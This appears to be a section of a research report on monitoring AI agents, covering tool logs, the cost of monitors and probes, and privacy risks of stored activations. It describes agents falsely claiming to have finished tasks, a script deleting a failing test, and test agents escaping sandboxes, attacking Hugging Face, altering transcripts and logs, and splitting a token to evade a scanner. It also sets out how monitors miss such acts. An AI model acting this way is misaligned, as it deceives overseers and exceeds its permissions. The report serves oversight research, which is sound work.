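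## Tool logs and the state of the environment

Tool logs and environment state come from the systems an agent acts on, while text and activations come from the model itself. If the recorder works and the agent can't alter it, the record stays accurate even when the agent is mistaken or dishonest.

These records can also contain evidence that no reader could find in the transcript, such as the commands inside a script that the agent called by name. With fixed weights, activations add no information to the text that the model has read and written, but a log can. If *L* is the log, *O* is that text and *Y* is whether the session is bad, then it is possible that

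*I*(*Y*; *L* given *O*) > 0.

### How often agents misreport their work

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files, such as the code of a billing service. A file counted as read if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. Its report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, usually because it claimed to have reviewed everything and otherwise because it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

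Nobody had told these agents to deceive, and the files were short enough for every model to read in full. Users report similar problems. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, 10.3% of reports involved an agent misstating what it had done. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after saying it had updated them all.

Smyth and colleagues found the unread files by checking the tool calls in each transcript, so a monitor that read the whole transcript could have caught the same false claims. An independent log adds more when the transcript is incomplete or wrong.

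### Kinds of record

| Record | What produces it | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-server log | The service that carries out a tool call | The request, the time and the result | Anything the agent does without that tool |
| Operating-system audit record | The operating system | Programs started, files opened or deleted, exit codes | The purpose of an action, and activity on other machines |
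| Network record | A gateway or firewall | Destinations, times and amounts of data | The content of encrypted traffic |
| File difference | Software that compares two copies of a folder | Lines and files added, changed or removed | Files that the agent only read, and changes it later undid |
| Database snapshot | The database software | The stored data at one moment | Who made a change, and changes reversed before the next snapshot |

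Logs and audit records list events, while file differences and snapshots compare the state of the environment at two moments. Suppose an agent copies a customer list, uploads the copy and then deletes the copy. The folder is the same before and after, so only a record of events would reveal the copying. But a file difference can show the net result of thousands of commands from a long session on one page.

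*Agent-Warden* (2026) explains that logging built into an agent's software can miss actions by scripts the agent generates, compiled programs and other processes it starts. Its system can capture many of those actions because it records processes and files in the kernel, the core of the operating system. *AgentSight* (2025) points out that such low-level records show what a program asked the operating system to do but not what the agent was trying to achieve, so they can't distinguish a harmless task from a malicious one. An operator therefore has reason to keep both kinds of record and link them.

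### Turning records into evidence

The operator must first capture the records somewhere the agent cannot reach. A log inside the agent's sandbox is easy to collect, but the agent may be able to edit it. A safer recorder runs where the agent has no permission to change anything and immediately sends each entry to separate storage. That storage also needs protection, partly because the entries may contain personal data.

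The operator can then make later changes detectable by linking the entries in a hash chain. A hash function *H* turns any input into a short code, and even a small change to the input gives a different code. The code for entry *i* is

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ),

where *r*ᵢ is the entry and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the code for the previous one. If somebody edits entry 40, its code no longer matches, and correcting that code breaks the match at entry 41. An intruder who controls the storage could recalculate every code from entry 40 onward, so the operator regularly copies the latest code to a separate system. The chain exposes changes to saved entries, but it can't expose an entry that was false when the recorder received it.

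Next, the operator matches the records to a session. Many agents may share a machine, so the software should attach a session identifier to every process and request. Without one, an investigator has to infer the session from timestamps and from which process started which. The operator should look for unmatched entries in both the transcript and the logs. A tool call with no log entry may never have run, and a log entry with no matching tool call may come from a script or another session.

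Finally, the operator compares the agent's account with the records, which must both be put in the same terms. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) translates an agent's plan, final report and log of tool calls into six types of action. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) provides a checklist for cases in which an agent says it has verified something. The reviewer finds the tool call that would support the claim, checks that it returned relevant data, and checks that the data support the claim.

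*MCAIR* (2026) reduces the comparison to two yes-or-no judgments. Let *E* be 1 if the record of the run supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task, and let *R* be 1 if the agent's report claims or strongly implies that it did. A false completion report is a case in which

*R* = 1 and *E* = 0.

An agent may not be at fault for failing at a task, but it is at fault if it misreports the failure. In an example from *HINTBench* (2026), an email tool returns an error and the agent tells the user that it sent the email.

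### An example: the missing test

Suppose the billing company asks an agent to add refunds in a second currency. The project has 40 tests, including one for this feature. The agent runs a script called finish.sh and then reports that all tests passed. The company has an audit record from the operating system and copies of the project from before and after the session.

| Source | What it contains |
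|---|---|
| Transcript | The agent runs finish.sh, which returns "Done" and exit code 0 |
| Audit record, 14:20:31 | The test program, started by finish.sh, ends with exit code 1 |
| Audit record, 14:20:33 | finish.sh deletes the file that tests refunds in the second currency |
| File difference | The project had 40 tests before the session and 39 after it |
| Final report | "All tests passed" |

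An exit code is a number that a program returns when it ends, and 0 means success. The test program failed, but the script that started it returned 0 because its last command succeeded. The transcript contains only the script's exit code.

The matched records show that the last test run failed, that the script deleted a test two seconds later and that nobody ran the tests again. The report is therefore false, because *R* is 1 and *E* is 0. Neither the failed run nor the deleted file would prove much alone, because agents often run tests, fix what fails and run them again, and programmers sometimes delete tests they no longer need.

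The records don't show whether the agent knew this. If it wrote finish.sh during the session, the transcript probably contains the script's text, and a reviewer can see that the agent arranged the deletion. If the script was already in the project, the agent may have taken "Done" to mean the tests had passed. The company can flag the false report either way, but it would need to examine the script's origin and the agent's reasoning to judge intent.

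### Scoring agents by what they changed

Benchmark designers can check the final state of the environment instead of relying on an agent's report. They list the changes a successful run must make and those it must not. For the billing task, the program must calculate refunds correctly in both currencies, and the agent must not have deleted any of the 40 original tests.

*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and modify other agents, applies this kind of check to claims as well as results. In one part, the researchers compared what each modified agent said about its work with logs of its effects, the resulting state and the files it produced. They found at least one contradiction in 13 of the 33 runs that delivered a working result to check.

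In two other parts of the benchmark, the researchers checked the coding agents' own completion reports against the records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. An operator with limited time could therefore check claims of success first.

Finding some of these contradictions required comparing versions of a file. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output on two test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. A monitor could detect this automatically by comparing the delivered file's hash with the hashes of the versions the agent ran.

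The final state of the environment is poor evidence of what an agent did when the task changes little. An agent that reviews 20 files and one that opens only 12 may leave the project in the same state, so detecting the false claims that Smyth and colleagues found would require a record of which files the agent opened. An agent may also reach the correct final state in a forbidden way.

These results count false reports. They don't measure how many more bad sessions a monitor would catch with the extra records. To measure that, researchers would need to test a monitor with and without the records, as they have done for probes. The result would depend heavily on which sessions they chose. Independent logs would add little for the file reviews, because the tool calls in the transcript already contradict the false claims, but they could add a lot for sessions like the finish.sh example.

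### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit software vulnerabilities, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The evaluation group METR examined their behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how to fool the test's automated scorer.

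Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI. Their main evidence was a copy of the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought.

The agents had a reason to falsify those transcripts, because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them to check whether they had solved the task in the permitted way. METR estimates that agents altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, so that some of the recorded tool activity differed from what had happened. Every alteration it found was a small and obvious test, but more sophisticated ones would have been harder to notice, and METR says it can't rule out having missed some.

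Agents also edited log files they could reach from their sandboxes. Those edits did not affect the transcripts METR read, because OpenAI recorded the transcripts by a different mechanism. But that mechanism relied on the system that carried out the agents' tool calls, and some agents had gained control of part of that system. A log stored safely elsewhere can still be false if the agent controls the component that sends data to it.

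OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool-use records affected the logs seen by its graders or monitors. This seems to conflict with METR's finding of altered outputs in the transcripts it received. The two reports may refer to different logs, in which case comparing them would help establish which actions took place.

METR could not query the model behind most of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers had no access either. METR therefore couldn't recreate a situation, change one detail and see whether the model still behaved the same way. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and examine complete transcripts or environments.

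The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure data, but they could request it, and OpenAI provided additional datasets. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so METR estimated the times and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

To check how complete the transcripts were, METR randomly sampled 100 messages and searched for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board. The dataset contained a little over 90% of that activity because many transcripts had small gaps.

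### What independent records could have settled

An independent command log could have shown which commands actually ran in the runs with altered transcripts. METR had to search for signs of tampering, and its automated search missed some cases that the investigators found in other ways. With a trustworthy log, METR could have compared every tool call with the matching entry and checked for alterations subtle enough to look normal in the transcript.

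OpenAI reports that some agents gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. They could have tampered with a recorder inside that machine, so the record would have needed to come from outside it.

Continuous records could also have supplied exact times and filled the gaps left when sandboxes reset. They might have shown whether agents had deleted any messages. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents materially changed the copy but can't rule it out. A separate copy of each message, made when an agent posted it, would have shown whether they did.

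Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions by the agents. Investigators recovered the actions from the agents' logs on an outside server and matched them with Hugging Face's own platform logs. This allowed them to establish that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently related to cybersecurity tests.

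Matching records across the two companies also helped to identify the attacker. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation. It had also seen the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI could have found the attack in the transcripts too, but it first had to know which agents to look at.

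Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, argues that METR's investigators mostly had the system's description of itself. This fairly describes the agents' reasoning and messages, but the transcripts also contained tool outputs, most of which METR had no reason to think were false. METR had little evidence of the agents' motives beyond their own reasoning and messages. A perfect command log would have shown that an agent attacked Hugging Face, but not that it hoped to learn about the scorer.

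The incident also shows a weakness of scoring by outcome. An agent passes an ExploitGym task by submitting data that is supposed to prove it broke into the target. The agents found a way to work out this data without breaking in. METR understands that OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had obtained the data, so this form of cheating would have earned a pass. A record of what happened on the target system could have shown that no break-in had occurred.

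### Effects without explanations

Several of the alarms in these incidents came from infrastructure records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's software flagged the intrusion by correlating signals from security records. OpenAI's investigation began after an alert about unusual requests involving user identities and permissions. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate case in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. Scientific American reports that unusual network traffic led AISI to declare that incident, and that one agent had edited its earlier activity to appear harmless when challenged.

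However, an alarm doesn't show why the activity is happening. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network for open connections. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were exchanging messages through a software repository, but the staff on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. A network scan can be part of an authorised security test or the start of an intrusion, and the network record may be identical in both cases.

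Written reasoning might have made the difference clearer. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the initial activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is retrospective but plausible, because many agents wrote openly that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI has since expanded that monitoring and added sensors on its machines, alongside network monitoring.

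Another difficulty is that investigators use AI to read large volumes of records, and an unreliable reader can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate log. Hugging Face used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and finished in hours work that would usually take days. METR also relied heavily on AI agents, because many of its transcripts were millions of tokens long. Those agents overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled it.

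Records may also be unreadable or lie outside the operator's systems. The agents encrypted many of the commands they sent to Hugging Face, and investigators could decipher most but not all of them. The agents also worked from a server that belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face. OpenAI's network records could at best have shown traffic to that server, and Hugging Face learned what happened there only because it recovered some of the server's logs while stopping the attack.

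## What each signal costs to collect and review

METR's investigators relied on AI agents to read the records of the July incident. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on API credits for this work, which pay for running a model on its developer's servers. This is about $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts, although some of the money went on analysing the agents' message board. METR also had to ask OpenAI to raise its limit from 40 million tokens per minute to 180 million and then 400 million.

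An investigation of one serious incident can justify that expense, but an operator can't spend $300 on every session. The cost of routine monitoring depends on how much text the monitor reads, how much data the operator keeps, and how many alarms people have to check.

### Tokens read and tokens written

Pramod and colleagues give a formula for the cost of a language-model monitor:

cost = *r* × (tokens read) + *w* × *S* × (tokens written).

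Here *r* and *w* are the prices of reading and writing one token, and *S* is the number of scores the monitor averages at each check. The token counts are totals over all the checks in a session.

Suppose a session has 100 messages of 1,000 tokens each, and the monitor writes 100 tokens per check. At $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, the cost depends mainly on how often the monitor rereads old messages.

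| What the monitor reads | Checks | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole session, once at the end | 1 | 100,000 | 100 | $0.10 |
| Each new message alone | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 | $0.15 |
| Everything so far, after every tenth message | 10 | 550,000 | 1,000 | $0.56 |
| Everything so far, after every message | 100 | 5,050,000 | 10,000 | $5.10 |

When a session doubles in length, reading each message alone costs twice as much, but rereading the whole session so far after every message costs about four times as much. In practice the gap is usually smaller, because monitors skip some messages and many services charge less for text they have recently processed.

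Writing can also become expensive if the monitor reasons step by step before giving a score, because it may write 10 to 100 times as many tokens. At 100 times, the writing in the last row would cost $5, about as much as the reading.

Reading the earlier messages improves detection. Pramod and colleagues compared two monitors that judged the agent's latest action. One saw only the current message, and the other saw the whole conversation up to that point. The extra context raised the AUROC from 92.1% to 98.5% on prompt injections and from 90.4% to 95.2% on decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. The monitor with more context was also more likely to raise its first alarm at a useful time.

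This context matters more for long-running agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that tried to reach other systems' private solutions. A scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the attempt, so the agent split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them when its program ran. Each step could look acceptable alone, so OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it.

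A smaller monitor can do this reading with less compute, but how much accuracy it loses depends on the threat. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, monitors that read the whole conversation kept an AUROC of at least 90% on ordinary decomposition attacks, even with a 2-billion-parameter model. On injections, the AUROC of the monitor that judged actions fell from 98% with 27 billion parameters to 81% with 2 billion.

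Operators can also check fewer actions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that reviews only actions crossing the boundary of a sandbox. They give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions:

- 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and run without review.
- 713 cross the boundary and receive the reviewer's approval.
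- 4 are rejected, after which the agent finds a safer way to continue.
- 3 are rejected and make the agent stop and ask the user.

Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 requests instead of 3. But this reduction relies on the sandbox to detect actions that cross its boundary, because this reviewer would not see any that the sandbox missed.

### Why a probe costs so little to run

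A probe reads activations that the model has already computed, so it doesn't require running a second model to read the text. A model the size of Llama 3.3 70B, with 70 billion parameters and activation vectors of 8,192 numbers, performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or 140 billion. A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each number in the vector, so probes on six layers would add about 98,000 operations per token, less than a millionth of the model's own work. A text monitor with 8 billion parameters would need about 16 billion operations for each token it read.

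Some probe designs need more computation. Hollinsworth and colleagues' method, for example, adds a follow-up question with two possible answers. If the question and one answer together are 20 tokens long, and the operator scores 100 steps with both answers, the agent's model has to process 4,000 extra tokens. That is 4% of a 100,000-token session, provided the software reuses the session's calculations instead of repeating them.

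Probes can save compute when they are used to stop agents that are likely to fail. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict, after each of an agent's first six rounds of interaction, whether the run would fail. They set thresholds meant to let at least 90% of the runs that would succeed finish. Across two environments and three small models, stopping the runs flagged by the probes saved between 24.7% and 60.2% of the tokens the agents would have generated. With a 95% target, the savings were between 13.6% and 45.0%.

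These probes predicted failure rather than misconduct, and an operator would have to accept stopping some runs that would have succeeded. Adding checks can increase these losses. Two successive checks that each let 98% of successful runs continue may together stop 2% to 4% of them, depending on how many of the same runs both would stop.

### Why operators discard activations

Activations are cheap to score but expensive to store. Suppose an operator saves vectors of 8,192 numbers from six layers, using two bytes for each number:

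6 × 8,192 × 2 = 98,304 bytes, or about 98 kilobytes per token.

The activations from a session of 100,000 tokens would take up about 9.8 gigabytes. The session's text, at roughly four bytes per token, would take up 0.4 megabytes, about 25,000 times less. A million such sessions would produce 9.8 petabytes of activations and 400 gigabytes of text. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing the activations would cost about $197,000 a month and storing the text about $8.

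Activations are also difficult to move, because servers that together process 10,000 tokens per second would have to save almost a gigabyte of them every second. Operators therefore usually score activations as the model runs and save only the scores. If six probes each produce a two-byte score per token, the scores take up only 1.2 megabytes per session.

The saved scores cover only what someone chose to measure at the time. An investigator who later builds a probe for a newly discovered kind of deception needs the original activations to run it on past sessions. Keeping activations only for flagged sessions would let the investigator check those sessions, but not the bad ones that the monitor missed.

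An investigator may be able to recreate the activations by running the saved text through the model again, as Ruan and colleagues did with their logged sessions. At $1 per million tokens, replaying a million 100,000-token sessions would cost $100,000, less than storing the activations from all of them for a month. Replaying only the sessions under investigation would cost far less.

Replay requires the model's original weights and the exact text it read, including its system prompt and any hidden reasoning. If someone has altered the transcript, the replay produces activations for the altered version. Replay becomes impossible once the developer deletes the weights. METR could not have replayed the July transcripts itself because OpenAI had deactivated the model behind most of the activity. A developer that discards activations therefore has a reason to keep the weights of models it withdraws.

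### Sending only some sessions to expensive monitors

Layered monitoring uses a cheap monitor on all traffic and more expensive ones on the sessions it passes on. If the cheap monitor costs *c*₁ per session, the next costs *c*₂ and a share *q* of sessions reaches it, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *q* × *c*₂.

The drawback of layered review is that a later layer can't catch a session it never receives. If the first layer passes on 90% of bad sessions and the second flags 95% of those, the system catches 85.5% of all bad sessions.

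OpenAI's internal monitoring system, which the company described in October 2026, reduces this problem by sending a model-based reviewer a random 5% of the traffic its activation probes do not flag, along with everything they do flag. An investigative agent then examines suspicious cases in more depth, and an automated investigation checks the agent's findings against other records before people respond.

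If the probes flag a share *f* of sessions and the system randomly selects a share *s* of the rest, the reviewer's load is

*q* = *f* + *s* × (1 − *f*).

With *f* at 2% and *s* at 5%, the reviewer reads

2% + 5% × 98% = 6.9% of sessions.

For every million sessions, reviewers would check 20,000 flagged sessions and 49,000 random ones. At $0.10 per review, this would cost $6,900, compared with $100,000 for reviewing every session. Most of the reviews come from the random sample, so improving the probes until they flagged only 1% of sessions would lower the share reviewed only from 6.9% to 5.95%.

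The operator can use the random sample to estimate how many bad sessions the probes miss. If the reviewer finds five bad sessions in it, the probes probably missed about 100, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 230. The estimate leaves out any bad sessions that the reviewer fails to recognise.

Random selection is unlikely to catch one agent acting alone, but it works better when many take part. If the probes miss *k* sessions from the same incident, the chance that at least one reaches the reviewer is

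1 − 0.95^*k*.

A random 5% sample of sessions has a 5% chance of including at least one session from an attack that involves a single session, 51% if the attack involves 14 and 95% if it involves 59. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a 5% sample would almost certainly have included some of their sessions.

When OpenAI tested the system on recorded incidents, the system flagged 79.6% of them as urgent and 91.4% for misalignment review. It could miss a larger share of all incidents, because the test included only known ones.

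In a replay of the July incident, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, which would have left time to intervene before they reached Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence about future incidents, because OpenAI already knew what had happened in this one. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff had let the same test continue after an earlier alarm.

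### Layers in a system that blocks requests

Anthropic uses a similar design to stop people from obtaining dangerous information from its models. Its *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a low-compute classifier that screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. The second classifier reads the model's reply together with the conversation that led to it, because a reply can look harmless out of context. The researchers also combined linear probes with separate classifiers, which improved accuracy and reduced compute.

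The complete system used 40 times less compute than running the baseline classifier on every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of production traffic. Google DeepMind achieved a similar reduction in compute, roughly fiftyfold, by pairing a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The first stage can have a low threshold, as in Claude Code's auto mode, because the second stage clears most of its false alarms. The operator has to run an extra check for each false alarm, but the user may never notice.

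### Running a thousand probes at once

An operator may want separate probes for many kinds of misconduct. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) tested whether a server could run 1,000 of them without slowing the model much.

Their probes use the named features of sparse autoencoders. The software records whether a feature is active at the last token, at any token or at least twice. It then combines a few of these yes-or-no values in a logical rule. A rule for catching false reports might be

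(feature A OR feature B) AND NOT feature C,

where A responds to invented results, B to concealed errors and C to fiction.

The average rule used 3.8 features and 3.5 logical operations. The server saves memory by computing only the selected features instead of running the full autoencoder, and by evaluating the rules with small lookup tables. With 1,000 probes running, the server kept 97% to 98% of its normal processing speed and 99.8% of its capacity for the key-value cache, the memory that stores attention information from earlier tokens and limits how many sessions a server can handle at once.

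Across 24 tasks on Gemma-2-9B, the small probes averaged 80.5% accuracy, compared with 81.7% for larger probes with access to all 16,000 features of an autoencoder. The larger probes read only one layer at the last token, and when Spanioli and David restricted the small probes in the same way, the gap grew to 7.6 percentage points. The best probes on raw activations were more accurate than both, but had no readable rule.

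A thousand probes can create far more work for reviewers than for the server. Suppose each one wrongly flags only 0.01% of harmless sessions and their errors are independent. The share of harmless sessions with at least one alarm would be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 = 9.5%.

Out of a million sessions, this would send about 95,000 harmless ones to the next layer. The operator would need stricter thresholds or a way to combine the scores before raising an alarm.

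### Input attributions and outside records

Input attributions can cost much more than reading the transcript. Applying leave-one-out to one action near the end of the example session would take about 100 extra runs of the model, one for each earlier message. Those runs would process almost 10 million tokens and cost about $10, while reading the whole session once costs $0.10. Methods that need fewer runs are cheaper, but an operator would still have good reason to save attribution for actions that another monitor has flagged.

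The storage a tool log needs depends on its level of detail. If a session produces 1,000 entries of 500 bytes each, the log takes half a megabyte, about as much as the transcript. An operating-system recorder may produce a million such entries, or 500 megabytes, when a program opens many files.

Giving even the small log to a language model would add roughly 125,000 tokens and more than double the cost of reading the session. Ordinary software can do much of this work more cheaply by matching log entries to tool calls and sending the model only the differences. In the missing-test example, a short program could find the failed test run and the deleted file, and the language model could then compare them with the agent's report.

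The storage needed to record environment state depends on whether the operator saves complete copies or only the changes. The differences between two versions of a code project may take only a few kilobytes. Two full snapshots of a 100-gigabyte database take 200 gigabytes, even if the agent changed one row. Many databases already keep a record of changes, which the operator can save instead.

### People's time

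Human review can cost more than the monitor. If a reviewer earns $60 an hour and spends ten minutes on each alarm, each alarm costs $10 to review. In the earlier example of a million sessions, a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate raised 10,089 alarms. Reviewing them would cost about $101,000, slightly more than having a language model read every session once. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% would save about $90,000, so an additional layer that achieved this would be worth up to nine cents per session.

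Reviewers also face many false alarms when AI systems examine agent logs. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which models caught about 98% of reward hacking but raised about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real cases. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewers would spend 500 hours on the false alarms and 333 on the real cases.

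Frequent interruptions for manual approval encourage users to turn it off. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated Codex users switched to a mode with no enforced restrictions. A monitor that requires too much human attention can therefore leave some sessions with less oversight than a more selective monitor would.

### Costs that come before any traffic

A text monitor can start from a written description of misconduct, but a probe needs labelled examples. Researchers can reuse some labels for a new model, such as most of those in the FIBS dataset. They still have to compute the new model's activations and train a new probe, because a direction that indicates deception in one model may mean something else in another.

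The operator must then set and test a threshold for the new probe. For a monitor that stops agents early, the number of test runs needed follows the same rule as for false positive rates. Ruan and colleagues calculate that to be 95% confident that at least 98% of successful runs will continue, an operator needs at least 149 successful test runs, none of which the monitor stops. These runs must be separate from those used to choose the threshold, and each new model needs a new set. Confirmed alarms can provide more labels for improving the monitor, although OpenAI restricts the use of monitor results in training the monitored models.

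Engineers also have to change the software that runs the model to expose activations, keep the probes working after updates, and send the probes' alarms to the people who will respond. A business that rents a model can't make these changes itself.

These fixed costs favour operators with a lot of traffic. Suppose building and maintaining a set of probes costs $200,000, and using them to select 6.9% of sessions for a text monitor saves about $93,000 per million sessions. The savings would cover the $200,000 after about 2.1 million sessions. OpenAI, which monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months, would reach that number within a month. A business with 10,000 sessions a month would need about 18 years, and would have to retrain the probes whenever it changed models.

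## What each signal reveals about users and other people

Someone who has a model's weights and the activations for every token can often recover the exact text. So even though people can't read activations as prose, a company should not treat them as anonymous or store and share them more freely than the conversation itself. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, point out that several ways of splitting a model's work between computers rely on the mistaken belief that activations are anonymous.

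### Why different prompts give different activations

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at their last token. The proof covers decoder-only transformers, the design behind most language models, in which each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it.

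For two prompts *s* and *s*′ and a model with weights *θ*, let *r* be the activation vector at the last token. The proof considers the squared distance

*d*(*θ*) = ‖*r*(*s*; *θ*) − *r*(*s*′; *θ*)‖².

The prompts share a vector only if *d* is 0. Because a transformer consists of very smooth functions, *d* is either 0 for every setting of the weights or 0 only on an extremely thin set of settings. The researchers constructed one setting in which the vectors differ, which rules out the first possibility. Randomly chosen starting weights have no chance of landing on the thin set, just as a dart has no chance of hitting an infinitely thin line, and training by gradient descent doesn't move them onto it.

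The proof assumes random starting weights, a finite number of training steps of limited size, and smooth functions throughout. Someone could deliberately build a model that it doesn't cover, for example by giving two tokens identical vectors. The proof also doesn't cover models whose weights are rounded to save memory, but the researchers found no two prompts with the same vector in models rounded to four bits. They also found none among about 5 billion pairs of prompts on ordinary models.

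An ideal reader of the text learns nothing more from the activations, as the discussion of probes explained. This result gives the converse. If *O* is the text and *A* the activations,

*H*(*O* given *A*) = 0,

so an ideal reader of the activations has no uncertainty left about the text.

Recovering prompts from activations is harder in practice. The paper's method needs the model's weights and the activations of every token at one layer. It works through the text in order, looking for the token that would produce each observed vector. In a test on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, it recovered all 100 prompts in an average of 28 seconds each, but the prompts were only 20 tokens long. In principle, the last token's vector is enough to identify the whole prompt, but the researchers did not offer an efficient way to recover the prompt from that vector alone.

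### Long prompts, deep layers and missing weights

Deeper layers represent more abstract properties of a text, so they might be expected to lose its wording. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested this on medical and coding prompts. They scored each reconstruction with

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of recovered tokens that match the original and recall is the share of original tokens recovered. From the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, they reconstructed a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens with an F1 of 87%.

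They also considered an outside auditor that receives activations but not weights. The auditor could run its own texts through the model and train a second model to translate activations back into words. On Llama 3.3 70B, this method reached an F1 of 91% on prompts about mental health but only 60% on coding prompts, which were less like the training texts. Withholding the weights therefore gives some protection, but not much when the auditor can guess what kind of text to expect.

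Słowikowski and Majewski recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly from the last layer of GPT-2 Small, and 97.5% when they let the method consider more candidates for each token. Most errors involved very common words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and commas. Names, technical terms and digits were much easier to recover, so even an imperfect reconstruction may contain the most sensitive details. The method required the model's weights, and the study tested only one small model, so it doesn't show how fast the method would be on a large one.

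Some newer models also compress earlier conversation into a recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that they update with each token. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) could infer private facts from a small part of this state even after the conversation had moved on to public topics. Deleting a message from the transcript would not remove its traces from a saved state.

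### Whether noise can protect stored activations

An operator could add random noise to activations before storing them, but a little noise is not enough. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that their method still works if the error in each vector is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, looked for noise that would protect a single stored vector without making it useless. A model given the noisy vector had to choose its usual next token at least half the time, and an attacker trying to pick out the right text from a list with 50,000 others had to succeed no more than half the time. None of the 1,536 noise settings tested met both conditions. Among the settings that held the attacker to that limit, the model chose its usual token between 10% and 20% of the time at three, and less than 10% of the time at the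 rest.

Noise can also seem to work because the attacker in the test is too simple. Suppose each vector has two numbers, and text A gives (0, 0) while text B gives (10, 1). A defender adds heavy noise to the first number only, and the stored vector for A becomes (9, 0). This is closer to B's vector, so a simple attacker picks B. An attacker who knows which number has the noise compares only the second number and correctly picks A. On Mistral-7B, noise concentrated like this cut a simple attacker's success to 7%, while equally disruptive noise of other kinds left it at 93% to 95%. An attacker who accounted for how the noise was distributed succeeded every time.

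Bell measured usefulness by the model's next-token choices, but a monitor only needs its probe to keep working, and a probe might work despite noise that ruins those choices. However, operators would keep full activations mainly for probes that nobody has built yet, and it is hard to predict which noise those probes could work with.

Changing the model itself may work better. Bell trained models that choose the next token using only a small part of each vector, which made it easier to hide the rest. The models' prediction loss rose by 1.18 to 2.15, which multiplies perplexity by about 3 to 9, and few developers would accept that. Operators can also scramble stored data reversibly. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes one such method, KV-Cloak, which reportedly reduces attackers' reconstructions to random noise with almost no loss of accuracy. Scrambling protects against theft, but not against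 a person or program permitted to unscramble the data.

### What a score gives away

A live probe can read activations as the model runs, output one number and keep nothing else. This exposes far less than a reviewer who reads the conversation. A two-byte score carries at most 16 bits of information. Picking out one 20-token prompt from all those possible with GPT-2's vocabulary takes

20 × log₂(50,257) ≈ 312 bits.

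Ordinary sentences are more predictable and need fewer bits, but a single score still can't encode a conversation. If an operator saves a score for every token, however, those scores could reveal something about the wording. In the earlier storage example, six probes produced three times as much data per session as the text itself. Keeping only the highest score from each session would avoid this risk.

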